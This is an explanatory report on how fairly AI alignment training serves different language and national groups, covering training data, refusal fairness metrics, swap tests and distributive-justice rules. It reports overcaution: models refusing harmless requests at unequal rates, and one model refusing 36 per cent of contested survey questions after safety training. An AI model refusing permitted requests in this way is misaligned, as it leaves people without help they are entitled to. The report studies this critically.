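# Does AI alignment serve the world's populations equitably? Fairness frameworks and how to measure them

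## What alignment training changes, and what it would mean for it to serve people fairly

Alignment training turns a raw language model, which can only continue a text, into an assistant that follows instructions, declines harmful requests and gives the kind of answer people prefer. Two people using the same assistant can benefit very differently from this training. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical school in a Canadian city where an administrator adopts an AI tool to tailor lessons to each pupil. Pupils who write in English have no trouble with the tool, but it often misreads the context or gives the wrong output when pupils write in the local French dialect.

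Most people would call this unfair, but it is harder to say exactly what makes it unfair. The French-speaking pupils may still be better off than they would be with a model that had no alignment training. The tool may also have worked poorly in their dialect before that training. And nobody has said how well it would have to work for them for the school to call the arrangement fair.

### From base model to assistant

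Developers start with a base model, a network pre-trained to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the internet. It holds a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect example prompts, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to produce similar answers. People write some of these answers, and other language models write many more. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) counted the languages in two such collections. UltraChat, which was used to train the assistant Zephyr, was 99.9 per cent English. The developers of Tülu 2, another assistant, also meant to train on English, but about 13 per cent of their examples were in other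 languages, mostly because the collection included chatbot conversations that users had shared online.

Preference tuning uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much the raters would like the answer. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly from the judgements. With either method, one pool of raters stands in for all users, including those who disagree with it. Some newer pipelines add a round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, for instance the result of a calculation.

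At every stage, somebody decides whose prompts, example answers and ratings to use. Developers have much more control over this than over pre-training data, where the mixture depends largely on what is on the internet, but outsiders can seldom see what they chose. OpenAI did describe the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, who were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Ryan and colleagues note that most people who have built human-written preference data since then have not published a description of their raters. Ratings can also come from a model instead of a person. Of the four chat models Ryan and colleagues studied, only Meta's Llama 2 Chat learned from human ratings, while the other three learned from ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4.

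In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models 220 times on different mixtures of languages, always with the same number of examples per language. When they trained on English plus one other language, accuracy in the added language was higher than with English alone, by a median of 8.4 points on maths problems and 9.3 points on writing commands for other software. English improved too, by 3.4 and 0.9 points. The two-language runs contained twice as many examples, so volume may explain part of the improvement, although the added examples were translations of the same problems. On these tasks, a developer could have helped the French-speaking pupils without making the model worse for the English-speaking ones. Low-resource languages, those with little digital text, gained little if they were also very unlike the languages in the mixture, unless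 the developers trained on them directly.

### Three benefits, and the harms of missing them

Alignment training can give people more useful answers, protection from harmful ones, and a model whose expressed opinions and values resemble their own. A test of one of these benefits is weak evidence about the others, and a group can gain on one while doing worse on another.

Alignment training can make a model much better at following Nigerian English while moving its survey answers towards those of Americans relative to Nigerians. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word game between speakers of Nigerian English and asked for the secret word. The base version of Mistral got about 8 per cent right, and supervised fine-tuning added 20 percentage points. The researchers also compared the models' answers to international survey questions with people's answers in each country. Every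 base model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and every aligned version agreed more with Americans. For Llama 2, agreement with Nigerians was 2.5 points higher than with Americans before alignment and 3.5 points lower after it. This change in the gap doesn't necessarily mean that agreement with Nigerians fell.

Training that protects people can also keep a model from representing their views. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Twenty-nine of the questions covered subjects that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and religious tolerance. One open model, OLMo-32B, refused these questions 9 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 19 per cent after preference tuning and 36 per cent after a final round of reinforcement learning. The answers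 it still gave moved closer to countries' survey averages, from 0.60 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is exact agreement, and then stayed there. Twenty-nine questions is a small set, but the result suggests that someone in Algiers who asks what Algerians think about a contested subject could get no answer from a model that might have given a fair one.

Earlier work on bias in language technology classifies harms by type. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) divides them into allocational harms, where an automated system distributes things like jobs or credit unfairly between social groups, and representational harms, where a system demeans a group, shows it in a worse light or fails to recognise that it exists. It counts unequal performance as representational. A later taxonomy, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), treats unequal performance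 as a separate category, quality-of-service harm. One of its examples is speech recognition that got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers, so some people had to change the way they talk to make the product work.

The categories overlap. Poor answers in a French dialect are a quality-of-service harm, and they become an allocational harm if a pupil loses a university place because of them. Blodgett and colleagues mainly object to researchers who never say what the harm is. Of the 146 papers on bias that they surveyed, 30 gave unfair allocation as a motive and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They want authors to state what is harmful, to whom and why. One of their questions for the field of natural language processing (NLP) is "For which speakers are NLP systems developed?" One answer appears in a story they repeat from the sociologist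 Ruha Benjamin. An Apple employee working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English for the voice assistant Siri asked about African American English, and the boss replied that Apple products were for the premium market.

How bad the service is also matters. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) distinguish between people who have no access to an assistant, people who have a worse version of a good assistant, and people whose only option is an assistant that actively harms them. They also ask whether failures fall at random or follow lines such as race, class, disability or language. A safety filter that blocks one message in a thousand at random is a nuisance, but if it mostly blocks messages from people who write in a particular way, those people have a complaint as a group.

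### Equality and equity

Equity means that each group gets what it has a fair claim to, which may be more than others get or something different, while equality means that all get the same. Researchers often use the word "equity" without saying what the claim rests on. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, reviewed 202 papers on equity and found a definition in 27 per cent of them. Some of those definitions were based on need, some on contribution, and some treated equity as equality.

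The three definitions of fairness lead to different conclusions about alignment training, so the choice among them can determine whether the training is judged fair before anything is measured. A developer who collects the same number of examples in every language treats the languages equally, but the assistant will still be better at English because the base model was. If fairness depends on need, the developer should spend more on the languages in which the assistant is weakest. If it depends on contribution, English speakers have the stronger claim, since most of the examples in the collections described above are in English.

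*Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026), a commentary from the field of educational testing, separates how a system treats people from how they fare as a result. In Suk's view, the aim of equity is to reduce unjust gaps in outcomes, and different treatment is only a means to that end. Personalised systems do not reduce these gaps by default, because their makers usually build them to raise the average result, which may widen a gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged. Suk grants that the aim is a value commitment, and it does depend largely on which gaps are judged unjust.

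Anyone measuring fairness must also decide which outcomes to count. Benchmark accuracy is convenient because it gives one number per group, but *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) points out that accuracy is only a means to what people want. Users of predictive text, for example, want messaging to be pleasant. Some fairness claims may not concern outcomes for individuals at all. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) gives the example of a state with several official languages, which may owe each language equal representation whether or not its speakers suffer any particular loss. In Canada, which is such a state, French-speaking pupils could have this complaint even if they could all switch to English without getting lower marks.

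### Level and change

A gap is the difference in score between two groups on the same model. A gain is the change in one group's score from the base model to the aligned model, and it can be negative. Simple arithmetic connects them:

gap after alignment = gap before alignment + (gain of the better-served group − gain of the other group)

Studies of finished assistants measure the final gap between populations, but not how much alignment contributed to it. For instance, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that seven models match opinion in the United States and Canada better than opinion in China, India or Indonesia. Pre-training could have produced the whole difference, or alignment could have increased or reduced it. Mihalcea and colleagues call bias from the pre-training data "knowledge bias" and bias that comes later "alignment bias", and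 their French dialect example could be either.

Comparing a model with its own base model helps show what alignment training changes. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested whether models from six families prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one in 101 languages. These are average scores for the largest model in each family; guessing would give 50.

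| Languages | Base model | After post-training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with the most web text | 97.9 | 94.5 | −3.3 |
| Thirty-six with little or none | 65.3 | 62.5 | −2.8 |
| Gap | 32.5 | 32.0 | |

Anyone who looked only at the finished models would see a gap of 32 points and might well blame alignment. All of it was there already. Post-training even narrowed it by about half a point, because in raw points the best-resourced languages lost slightly more. But 65 is only 15 points better than guessing, and as a share of what the models knew beyond chance, the averages imply a loss of about 18 per cent for the low-resource languages and 7 per cent for the others. Chen and Jumelet prefer the proportional measure and conclude that low-resource languages pay the most. Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on the fairness standard. (The bottom group also includes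 Gothic, which has no living speakers to serve, so the average is not a clean measure of anybody's treatment.)

Results on other measures are mixed. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares base and post-trained models from three families and finds that post-training mostly preserves the stereotyped preferences from pre-training, changing their strength only modestly. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) follows one OLMo 2 model through its training stages and finds that post-training moved its answers closer to people's answers in the World Values Survey but further from those in two other survey collections.

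A gap inherited from the base model can still be unfair. Users only use the finished assistant, and experiments by Dhaliwal and colleagues suggest that developers can shrink such a gap to some extent through their choice of training languages. Comparing the assistant with its base model gives evidence about who or what produced the gap, but doesn't determine what anyone is owed.

Comparing base models with post-trained ones is also imperfect, because base models are bad at following instructions and can score equally badly for everyone. In the word game that Ryan and colleagues used, base models got only about 5 to 8 per cent right in every dialect. Scores that low could hide differences in understanding, which complicates their finding that alignment widened the gap between dialects. Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text and post-trained models in a chat format, so some of the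 loss they measured may come from the format. They also could not tell which part of post-training was responsible, because the developers have not published their procedures.

A stronger design trains each base model on each set of instruction data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this with two models and two datasets, though it studies human-like reasoning errors rather than gaps between groups. A bias that stays with the base model whichever data is used more likely comes from pre-training, and one that changes with the data more likely comes from fine-tuning. The method requires full access to the base models, data and training recipes, which few developers of widely used assistants provide.

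## Statistical tests of group fairness and what carries over to language models

Researchers developed most statistical tests of fairness for systems that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Much of an assistant's work doesn't involve decisions like this, but choosing whether to answer or refuse a request does. A model can treat groups unfairly by refusing harmless requests more often when they come from one group, which denies those people help, or by answering more of the harmful requests that arrive in one language, which gives speakers of that language less protection.

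### Three criteria applied to refusals

Suppose that every request is either harmful or harmless, and that the model either answers it or refuses. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Correct | False refusal |
| Harmful request | Missed harm | Correct |

Demographic parity requires the model to refuse the same share of each group's requests. It is the easiest criterion to check because nobody has to decide which requests were harmful. But because it ignores harmfulness, a model that makes no mistakes will fail the test if a larger share of one group's requests is harmful. Similarly, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of refusals, reports that raw refusal rates can mislead because the toxic and benign parts of a test set mention different groups with different frequency.

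Error-rate parity, also known as equalised odds, requires a model to make each kind of mistake at the same rate for every group. The two rates are the false-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests that the model refuses) and the missed-harm rate (the share of harmful requests that it answers). The criterion therefore covers both kinds of unfairness described above.

Calibration applies to scores, such as a safety classifier's estimates of how likely requests are to be harmful. The scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of requests that score 0.7 are harmful in every group. Once the system turns scores into refusals, the closest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires the same share of refused requests to be harmful in each group. Without predictive parity, a company that suspended accounts after repeated refusals would punish more innocent users in a language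 where refusals were less reliable.

"Group" can mean the people who send the requests or the people the requests are about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sent models harmful requests targeting different nationalities. Refusal rates were consistently among the lowest when the targets were American, Canadian or French, and among the highest when they were Mexican. Because all the requests were harmful, a lower refusal rate means less protection for the people targeted.

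### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that one equation relates these quantities. The paper is about predicting which defendants will reoffend, but the algebra applies equally to refusals. Let p be the share of a group's requests that are harmful, FPR the false-refusal rate, FNR the missed-harm rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of refusals that are correct.

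Out of N requests, pN are harmful, and the model refuses (1 − FNR) × pN of those. By the definition of PPV, each correct refusal comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false refusals, and dividing by the (1 − p)N harmless requests gives the rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p is different, FPR has to be different too. Here are two groups that send 1,000 requests each:

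| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 500 | 200 |
| Harmless requests | 500 | 800 |
| Harmful requests refused | 400 | 160 |
| Harmless requests refused | 100 | 40 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Missed-harm rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-refusal rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone who asks a harmless question is four times as likely to be refused in group A as in group B, and the only difference between the groups is how many harmful requests other people send. A developer could lower group A's false-refusal rate to 5 per cent, but this would change either how reliable refusals are in that group or how many harmful requests the model refuses. If the model still refused 80 per cent of harmful requests, 94 per cent of its refusals in group A would be correct, compared with 80 per cent in group B. If refusals stayed equally reliable in both groups, the model would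 have to answer 80 per cent of group A's harmful requests.

The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to score defendants by their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis showed that both claims were right. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and no imperfect tool could pass both tests when the rates were that far apart.

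Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions, which were calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who will reoffend, and equal average scores across groups among people who won't. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning the same share of people who reoffend. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

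Both exceptions matter for language models. Greater accuracy reduces the conflict. If, in both groups, 99 per cent of refusals were correct and the model missed 1 per cent of harmful requests, the false-refusal rate would be 1 per cent for group A and 0.25 per cent for group B. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 0.75.

If a benchmark uses the same prompts translated into every language, the base rate of harmful prompts is the same in each, and a model can in principle satisfy all the criteria. In actual use, the base rate depends on who writes in each language and why, so it is hard to equalize. The benchmark's error rates can still be a fair guide to actual use if its prompts resemble real ones. How often a refusal is correct can't be inferred this way, because it changes with the mix of requests.

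When error-rate parity and predictive parity conflict, error-rate parity seems the better criterion to keep for refusals. A person with a harmless question has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of refusal, whatever other speakers of the same language ask for. Predictive parity matters mainly when someone acts on the refusals. But error-rate parity depends on agreement about which requests are harmful, and a question about blasphemy may look harmless in one country and not in another. It also does not measure how good the service is, since a developer could achieve it by refusing more of everybody's harmless questions.

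### Can a general-purpose model be fair in general?

Refusals are unusually easy to test, because each response can be counted as a yes or a no. A request for a poem or a cover letter has no such outcome to count, and *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) points out that criteria like demographic parity apply only where a system makes a classification decision. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) goes much further, arguing that fairness as the established technical frameworks define it is intractable for a general-purpose language model, even on a single non-trivial measure. It gives several separate reasons, some much stronger than others.

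Fairness through unawareness holds that a system is fair if it never sees sensitive attributes such as gender or national origin. A lender can delete a column from a spreadsheet, but text is full of these attributes. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a woman called Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" leaves the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil. Models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from ordinary Reddit posts. This argument is hard to dispute, but it only counts against a standard that was already weak, because other information such as a postcode can stand in for the missing attribute. Unawareness isn't even desirable for language groups, because an assistant has to notice that a pupil is writing in French.

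Another reason is that group criteria must be checked on a particular population. A court's risk tool serves one jurisdiction, and officials can check it on the people who live there, whereas a general-purpose model serves anyone who uses it. Anthis and colleagues rely here on a result from *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021). A fair representation is data transformed once so that any classifier others build on it will be fair. Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful representation can guarantee this for every task.

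Their simplest proof starts from the fact that any rule that doesn't treat everyone alike must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If half the population is like the first person and half is like the second, the rule accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other, which is the worst possible violation of demographic parity. A language model that refuses one question in Swahili and answers one in English would violate parity just as badly if those were the only questions anyone asked.

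Lechner and colleagues proved a similar result for error-rate parity, with an exception for rules that make no mistakes. They also considered two different tasks on the same population, where the groups' true success rates differ on at least one task. Unless the tasks are exact opposites, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both and also guarantee that every classifier built on it has equal error rates on both. This is because the perfect classifier for one task can also be used for the other, and the guarantee would require it to have equal error rates there too.

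These proofs rule out a guarantee that holds for the worst population anyone could construct and for every classifier a malicious user could build. They do not prevent a developer from measuring error rates among the actual speakers of fifty languages and making the gaps small. Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable when the designer knows the population in advance.

Anthis and colleagues also argue that different uses require different kinds of fairness. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to know it, so removing gender information from a model for lending makes it worse for medicine. They say that current methods are not precise enough to avoid this, but the evidence is mixed. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used preference tuning to reduce gender bias in three open models, then tested them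 on questions about nine attributes, including age, religion and disability. Accuracy rose on every attribute when the researchers pooled all the questions, but these averages hid declines on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. On those questions, accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three models, and in Llama 3.1 it also fell on sexual orientation and disability. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so part of the improvement may reflect practice with the format.

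Their last reason is that a system built from fair parts can be unfair. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved this in *Fairness Under Composition* with the example of two advertisers competing for one slot on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advert half the time. A grocery firm bids for the first person 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, because the first buys more groceries, and it outbids the employer whenever both bid. The first person then sees the job advert 10 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, although neither advertiser did anything unfair.

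AI assistants are also built from parts. Suppose a safety filter and the model behind it each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of harmless requests in both English and Hindi. If their errors fall on the same requests in English but on different ones in Hindi, the whole product wrongly refuses 10 per cent of harmless requests in English and 20 per cent in Hindi. This is a good reason to test the whole product and not just the model, but a product built from parts isn't necessarily unfair. Dwork and Ilvento also constructed fair systems from parts, for instance by picking one advertiser at random before considering who the person is.

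Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically or measure how far a real model could partly satisfy the existing criteria, and that new frameworks might avoid the problems. Their argument does establish that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair for everyone in every use. They recommend evaluating particular uses, with a stated population and a stated harm, and they want developers to share data on how people really use their models. The Canadian school could run such an evaluation because it knows who its pupils are and what they use the tool for. It could compare how often the tool misreads a question in English and in the local French dialect.

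### When identical answers are unfair

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them test whether a model gives everybody the same answer. A model could get a perfect score on those 32 by ignoring group differences, even where the differences matter. In one of the paper's examples, a clothing shop that forbids headwear at work is interviewing applicants. American law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice, so the shop may forbid a baseball cap but not a hijab, and a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

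Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. They used two measures:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness takes the number of those correct answers and divides it by the same number plus the times the model singled out a group when it should have treated both alike.

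Of the ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on popular fairness benchmarks, scoring 0.95 or more out of 1. But they rarely passed 0.75 on the new measures of difference awareness and contextual awareness, where guessing scores about a third. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased nearly always made difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was after being given such an instruction.

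Four of the eight sets deal explicitly with the United States, and the others probably reflect Western norms. Four also depend on contestable values, such as whether a false assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. But identical treatment can fail a group even when no contestable values are involved, and this is clearer between countries than within one. Someone in Toronto who asks for the emergency number needs 911, and someone in Paris needs 112. A model that told both of them 911 would treat them identically but give the person in Paris the wrong number. Error-rate parity handles this case well because it compares how often each group gets a correct answer, and the correct answers can differ.

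### What swapping a name, country or dialect can show

Counterfactual tests change one detail about a person, keep the rest of the prompt fixed and compare the answers. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations on a large scale, changing only the user's name. They found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. A language model used to grade the answers flagged harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs of answers. Its ratings agreed closely with people's on gender but less well on race. Across four models, gender biases were roughly three to twelve times larger before reinforcement learning than after, so on this measure alignment training made the treatment of men and women more equal.

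A swap can also produce differences that have nothing to do with the group. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to DeepSeek-R1 and found that changing the patient's gender changed 14.9 per cent of its answers, while rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1 per cent, a statistically indistinguishable rate. When they applied this kind of control to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method still found a clear gender bias in how models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can detect real effects, even small ones.

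*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, swaps a patient's gender and name together. As a control, it also replaces the name with another from the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If this changes the ranking as much as the first swap does, the model is reacting to the particular name and not to the group. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals under different user personas and found that the choice of model had the largest influence, followed by the task and then the persona.

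Researchers also have to decide how to signal the group, and different signals can give different results. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compares users who state that they are Black or Singaporean with users who write their instruction in an imitation of African American English or Singapore English. One of the two models tested never refused. The other failed to complete the task more often for a user who stated that he was Black than for one who stated that he was white, but this gap almost disappeared when dialect was the signal. Nearly all of these failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so they are weak evidence about safety training. The results still suggest that a test with stated identities can't replace a test with dialects. Group labels can also be too crude. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varies nationality by describing the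 user as US-born or as an immigrant, so Canadian and Cambodian immigrants are in the same group.

Even a well-controlled swap keeps the request the same, while real groups differ in what they ask and how they write. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses these differences. Putting "I am from Nigeria" in front of a question in standard American English tests how a model treats someone who says they are Nigerian. A model could pass every name and country swap and still serve most Nigerians badly, because it might not understand Nigerian English or know enough about Nigerian tax law to help with the questions Nigerians have.

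Failing a swap test doesn't prove that a model is unfair. Yang and colleagues stress that their method measures how sensitive a model is to an attribute, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. If changing the user's country from Canada to France changes the emergency number in the answer, the change is correct. For a country swap, researchers therefore need someone who knows each country to write the correct answer for that version of the question. They then compare how often the model answers each version correctly.

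## Rules for judging gains that are shared unequally

Alignment training rarely helps every group equally. For example, it may greatly improve an assistant for all its users, but improve it nearly twice as much for Americans as for Indians. The Indian users then have a better assistant than before but are further behind the Americans. Whether this is unfair to them depends on the rule used to judge it. The four main rules are that the groups should end up equal, that people who are worse off should have priority, that everyone should have enough, and that the total benefit should be as large as possible.

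### A guessing game in three kinds of English

The word-game experiment by Ryan and colleagues is a good test case for the rules because it scored models before and after alignment training. The conversations come from *MD3* (2023), a collection of several thousand dialogues between English speakers in India, Nigeria and the United States. In the game, taboo, one player describes a secret word without using any word on a forbidden list, and the other tries to guess it. For example, one American player described Steve Jobs as the head of a company whose symbol is a bitten fruit.

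Ryan and colleagues kept only the games the human players won. They gave each model a short description of the game and the transcript up to just before the right guess, then asked for the secret word. An answer was correct if it contained that word and none of the forbidden ones.

The main models were versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with about 7 billion parameters. Before alignment, Llama 2 got about 5 per cent right and Mistral about 8 per cent, and the dialects differed by only about one percentage point. Supervised fine-tuning then helped Mistral a great deal. The researchers tested two fine-tuned versions: Mistral SFT, trained on the almost entirely English UltraChat collection, and OpenChat, trained on a broader mixture.

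| | Base Mistral | Gain, Mistral SFT | Gain, OpenChat | OpenChat's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | about 8% | +29.3 | +36.3 | about 44% |
| Nigerian English | about 8% | +20.3 | +27.9 | about 36% |
| Indian English | about 8% | +15.2 | +20.3 | about 28% |

Preference tuning changed the scores much less, although it did significantly raise the American score of Zephyr, which is built on Mistral SFT.

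With OpenChat, Indian English speakers are the worst-off group, but their score has more than tripled. The gap between them and Americans has grown from about one point to 16 points.

Dialect may not explain the whole gap. Each group's score comes from its own conversations, so the American players may have given clearer clues. The base scores may also be too low to reveal earlier differences, which an easier task would help to show. *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding* (Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi, 2024) builds one from the same collection, in which the model picks the hidden word from a list. Taking the scores at face value is enough to compare the rules, though.

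### The four rules

Strict equality requires every group to have the same score. The argument for it is that growing up in Chennai rather than Chicago doesn't make anyone deserve a worse assistant, so any difference is arbitrary. Since the three groups started level, equal gains and equal final scores are equivalent here. Where groups start far apart, equal gains would preserve the original gap, and an egalitarian would have to say whether gains or final scores should be equal. By this rule, base Mistral is fairer than OpenChat, even though it is worse for every group.

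Under the priority rule, a benefit counts for more if the people who receive it are worse off. One way to calculate this is to add up the square roots of the scores, because a square root rises more slowly as the score gets higher. Suppose OpenChat's developers could next add either 12 points to the American score or 10 points to the Indian one. The first option gives the larger total score. But it raises the square root of the American score by 0.85, while the second raises the square root of the Indian score by 0.87, so the priority rule narrowly favours the second. The main difficulty is that the rule doesn't specify how much priority to give. A cube root would favour Indian speakers more strongly, and it is hard to justify choosing one root over the other.

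Maximin is the extreme version, in which only the worst-off group counts. A single extra point for Indian English would then be better than 12 points for American English. The political philosopher John Rawls defended a rule of this kind for the basic institutions of a society, which he called the difference principle. Maximin allows inequality as long as it raises the bottom, and this appeals to people who think that a fair arrangement is one that even the person who does worst under it could accept. The usual objection is that it would give up any benefit to the rest, however large, for a tiny one at the bottom. (The report returns later to maximin as a goal for training.)

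Sufficiency requires everyone to be above some threshold, and differences above it don't matter. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) describes a case in which sufficiency is much more plausible than equality. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four, all ten die, but an unequal division could save eight. Similarly, if a developer divides a small budget for training examples equally among hundreds of languages, the assistant may not become good enough to use in any of them.

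The threshold is also the rule's weak point, because somebody has to choose it and the choice can reverse the result. A simple count of people above the threshold also leaves out any gains to people who remain below it. That makes sense for Hertweck and colleagues' example of a medicine that works only as a whole pill, but less so for an assistant, which can become gradually more useful.

The last rule is to make the total benefit as large as possible, counting each unit the same whoever gets it. The rule is impartial in that sense, and it directs effort to where it does the most good. But it allows a developer to take 10 points from Indian speakers to give 11 to the same number of Americans, who were already ahead.

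Philosophers usually apply such rules to individuals, while most fairness tests compare group averages. Hertweck and colleagues therefore recommend checking both how far individuals are from what the rule requires and whether the shortfalls are concentrated in particular groups. For example, an assistant might work well enough for 95 per cent of its users, which is close to sufficiency, while the other 5 per cent consist of all the speakers of one language. Conversely, a bank that decides on loans by tossing a coin treats groups equally on average but treats individuals arbitrarily.

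### Levelling down

A gap can close either when the worse-served group improves or when the better-served group gets worse. If equality is all that matters, both outcomes are equally good. A developer could remove OpenChat's 16-point gap by making it give Americans wrong answers until their score also fell to 28 per cent, but no Indian or Nigerian speaker would be better off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to strict equality.

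In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common methods for making algorithms fair level down in practice. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can move the Black patients about whom it is least certain from "low risk" to "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and eventually there are too many false alarms to continue. If there is still a gap, the designers can close it only by moving uncertain white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". Doctors will then miss more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

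This result can occur without anyone intending it. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies a parity condition, and changing uncertain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard datasets. In the results they present, the gap closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. Such a drop is easy to miss because fairness reports often give only the difference between groups, not each group's rate.

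Mittelstadt and colleagues are concerned with levelling down, in which the better-off group loses and no one else benefits. A small model that became slightly worse at American English because it had learned more Indian English would be a different case, since one group's loss would come from helping another. The priority rule might well support that trade-off.

Alignment training may have levelled down in one respect. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) measured how closely models' replies match the user's variety of English. The open model OLMo-2-7B scored 0.413 for informal English before post-training and 0.009 after preference tuning. In a somewhat different test, it scored only 0.022 for the grammar of African American English before post-training. Post-training made replies more standard for users of every variety, so informal writers lost nearly all of their advantage and speakers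 of African American English gained nothing. This is levelling down only if people want replies in their own variety, and some may prefer standard English.

Egalitarians have several answers to the objection. The simplest is that most of them are pluralists, who care about how well off people are as well as how equal they are. A pluralist can say that OpenChat is worse than base Mistral in one respect, because it is less equal, but still much better overall. I think this answer works, but it makes the view less definite, since the pluralist has to decide how much weight to give equality.

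Another answer is that a gap can itself do harm. Inequality can breed arrogance in people who are ahead and a loss of self-respect in people who are behind. It can also have material effects where people compete. Suppose an Indian and an American freelancer use the same assistant to bid for the same work, and it improves for both but more for the American. The Indian freelancer may then lose jobs and be worse off than before, even though the scores show a gain for both. This is a much stronger argument against a gap in help with job applications than against one in help with cooking.

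Levelling down can also be a form of protest. Benton County, Oregon, was about to extend marriage to same-sex couples when opponents sued, and it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the question. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could protest similarly by temporarily limiting a model's performance for the better-served group. That group often includes the most valuable customers, so the company would have a strong reason to fix the model for everybody. But when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which treated Black and white residents alike but plainly insulted the Black residents.

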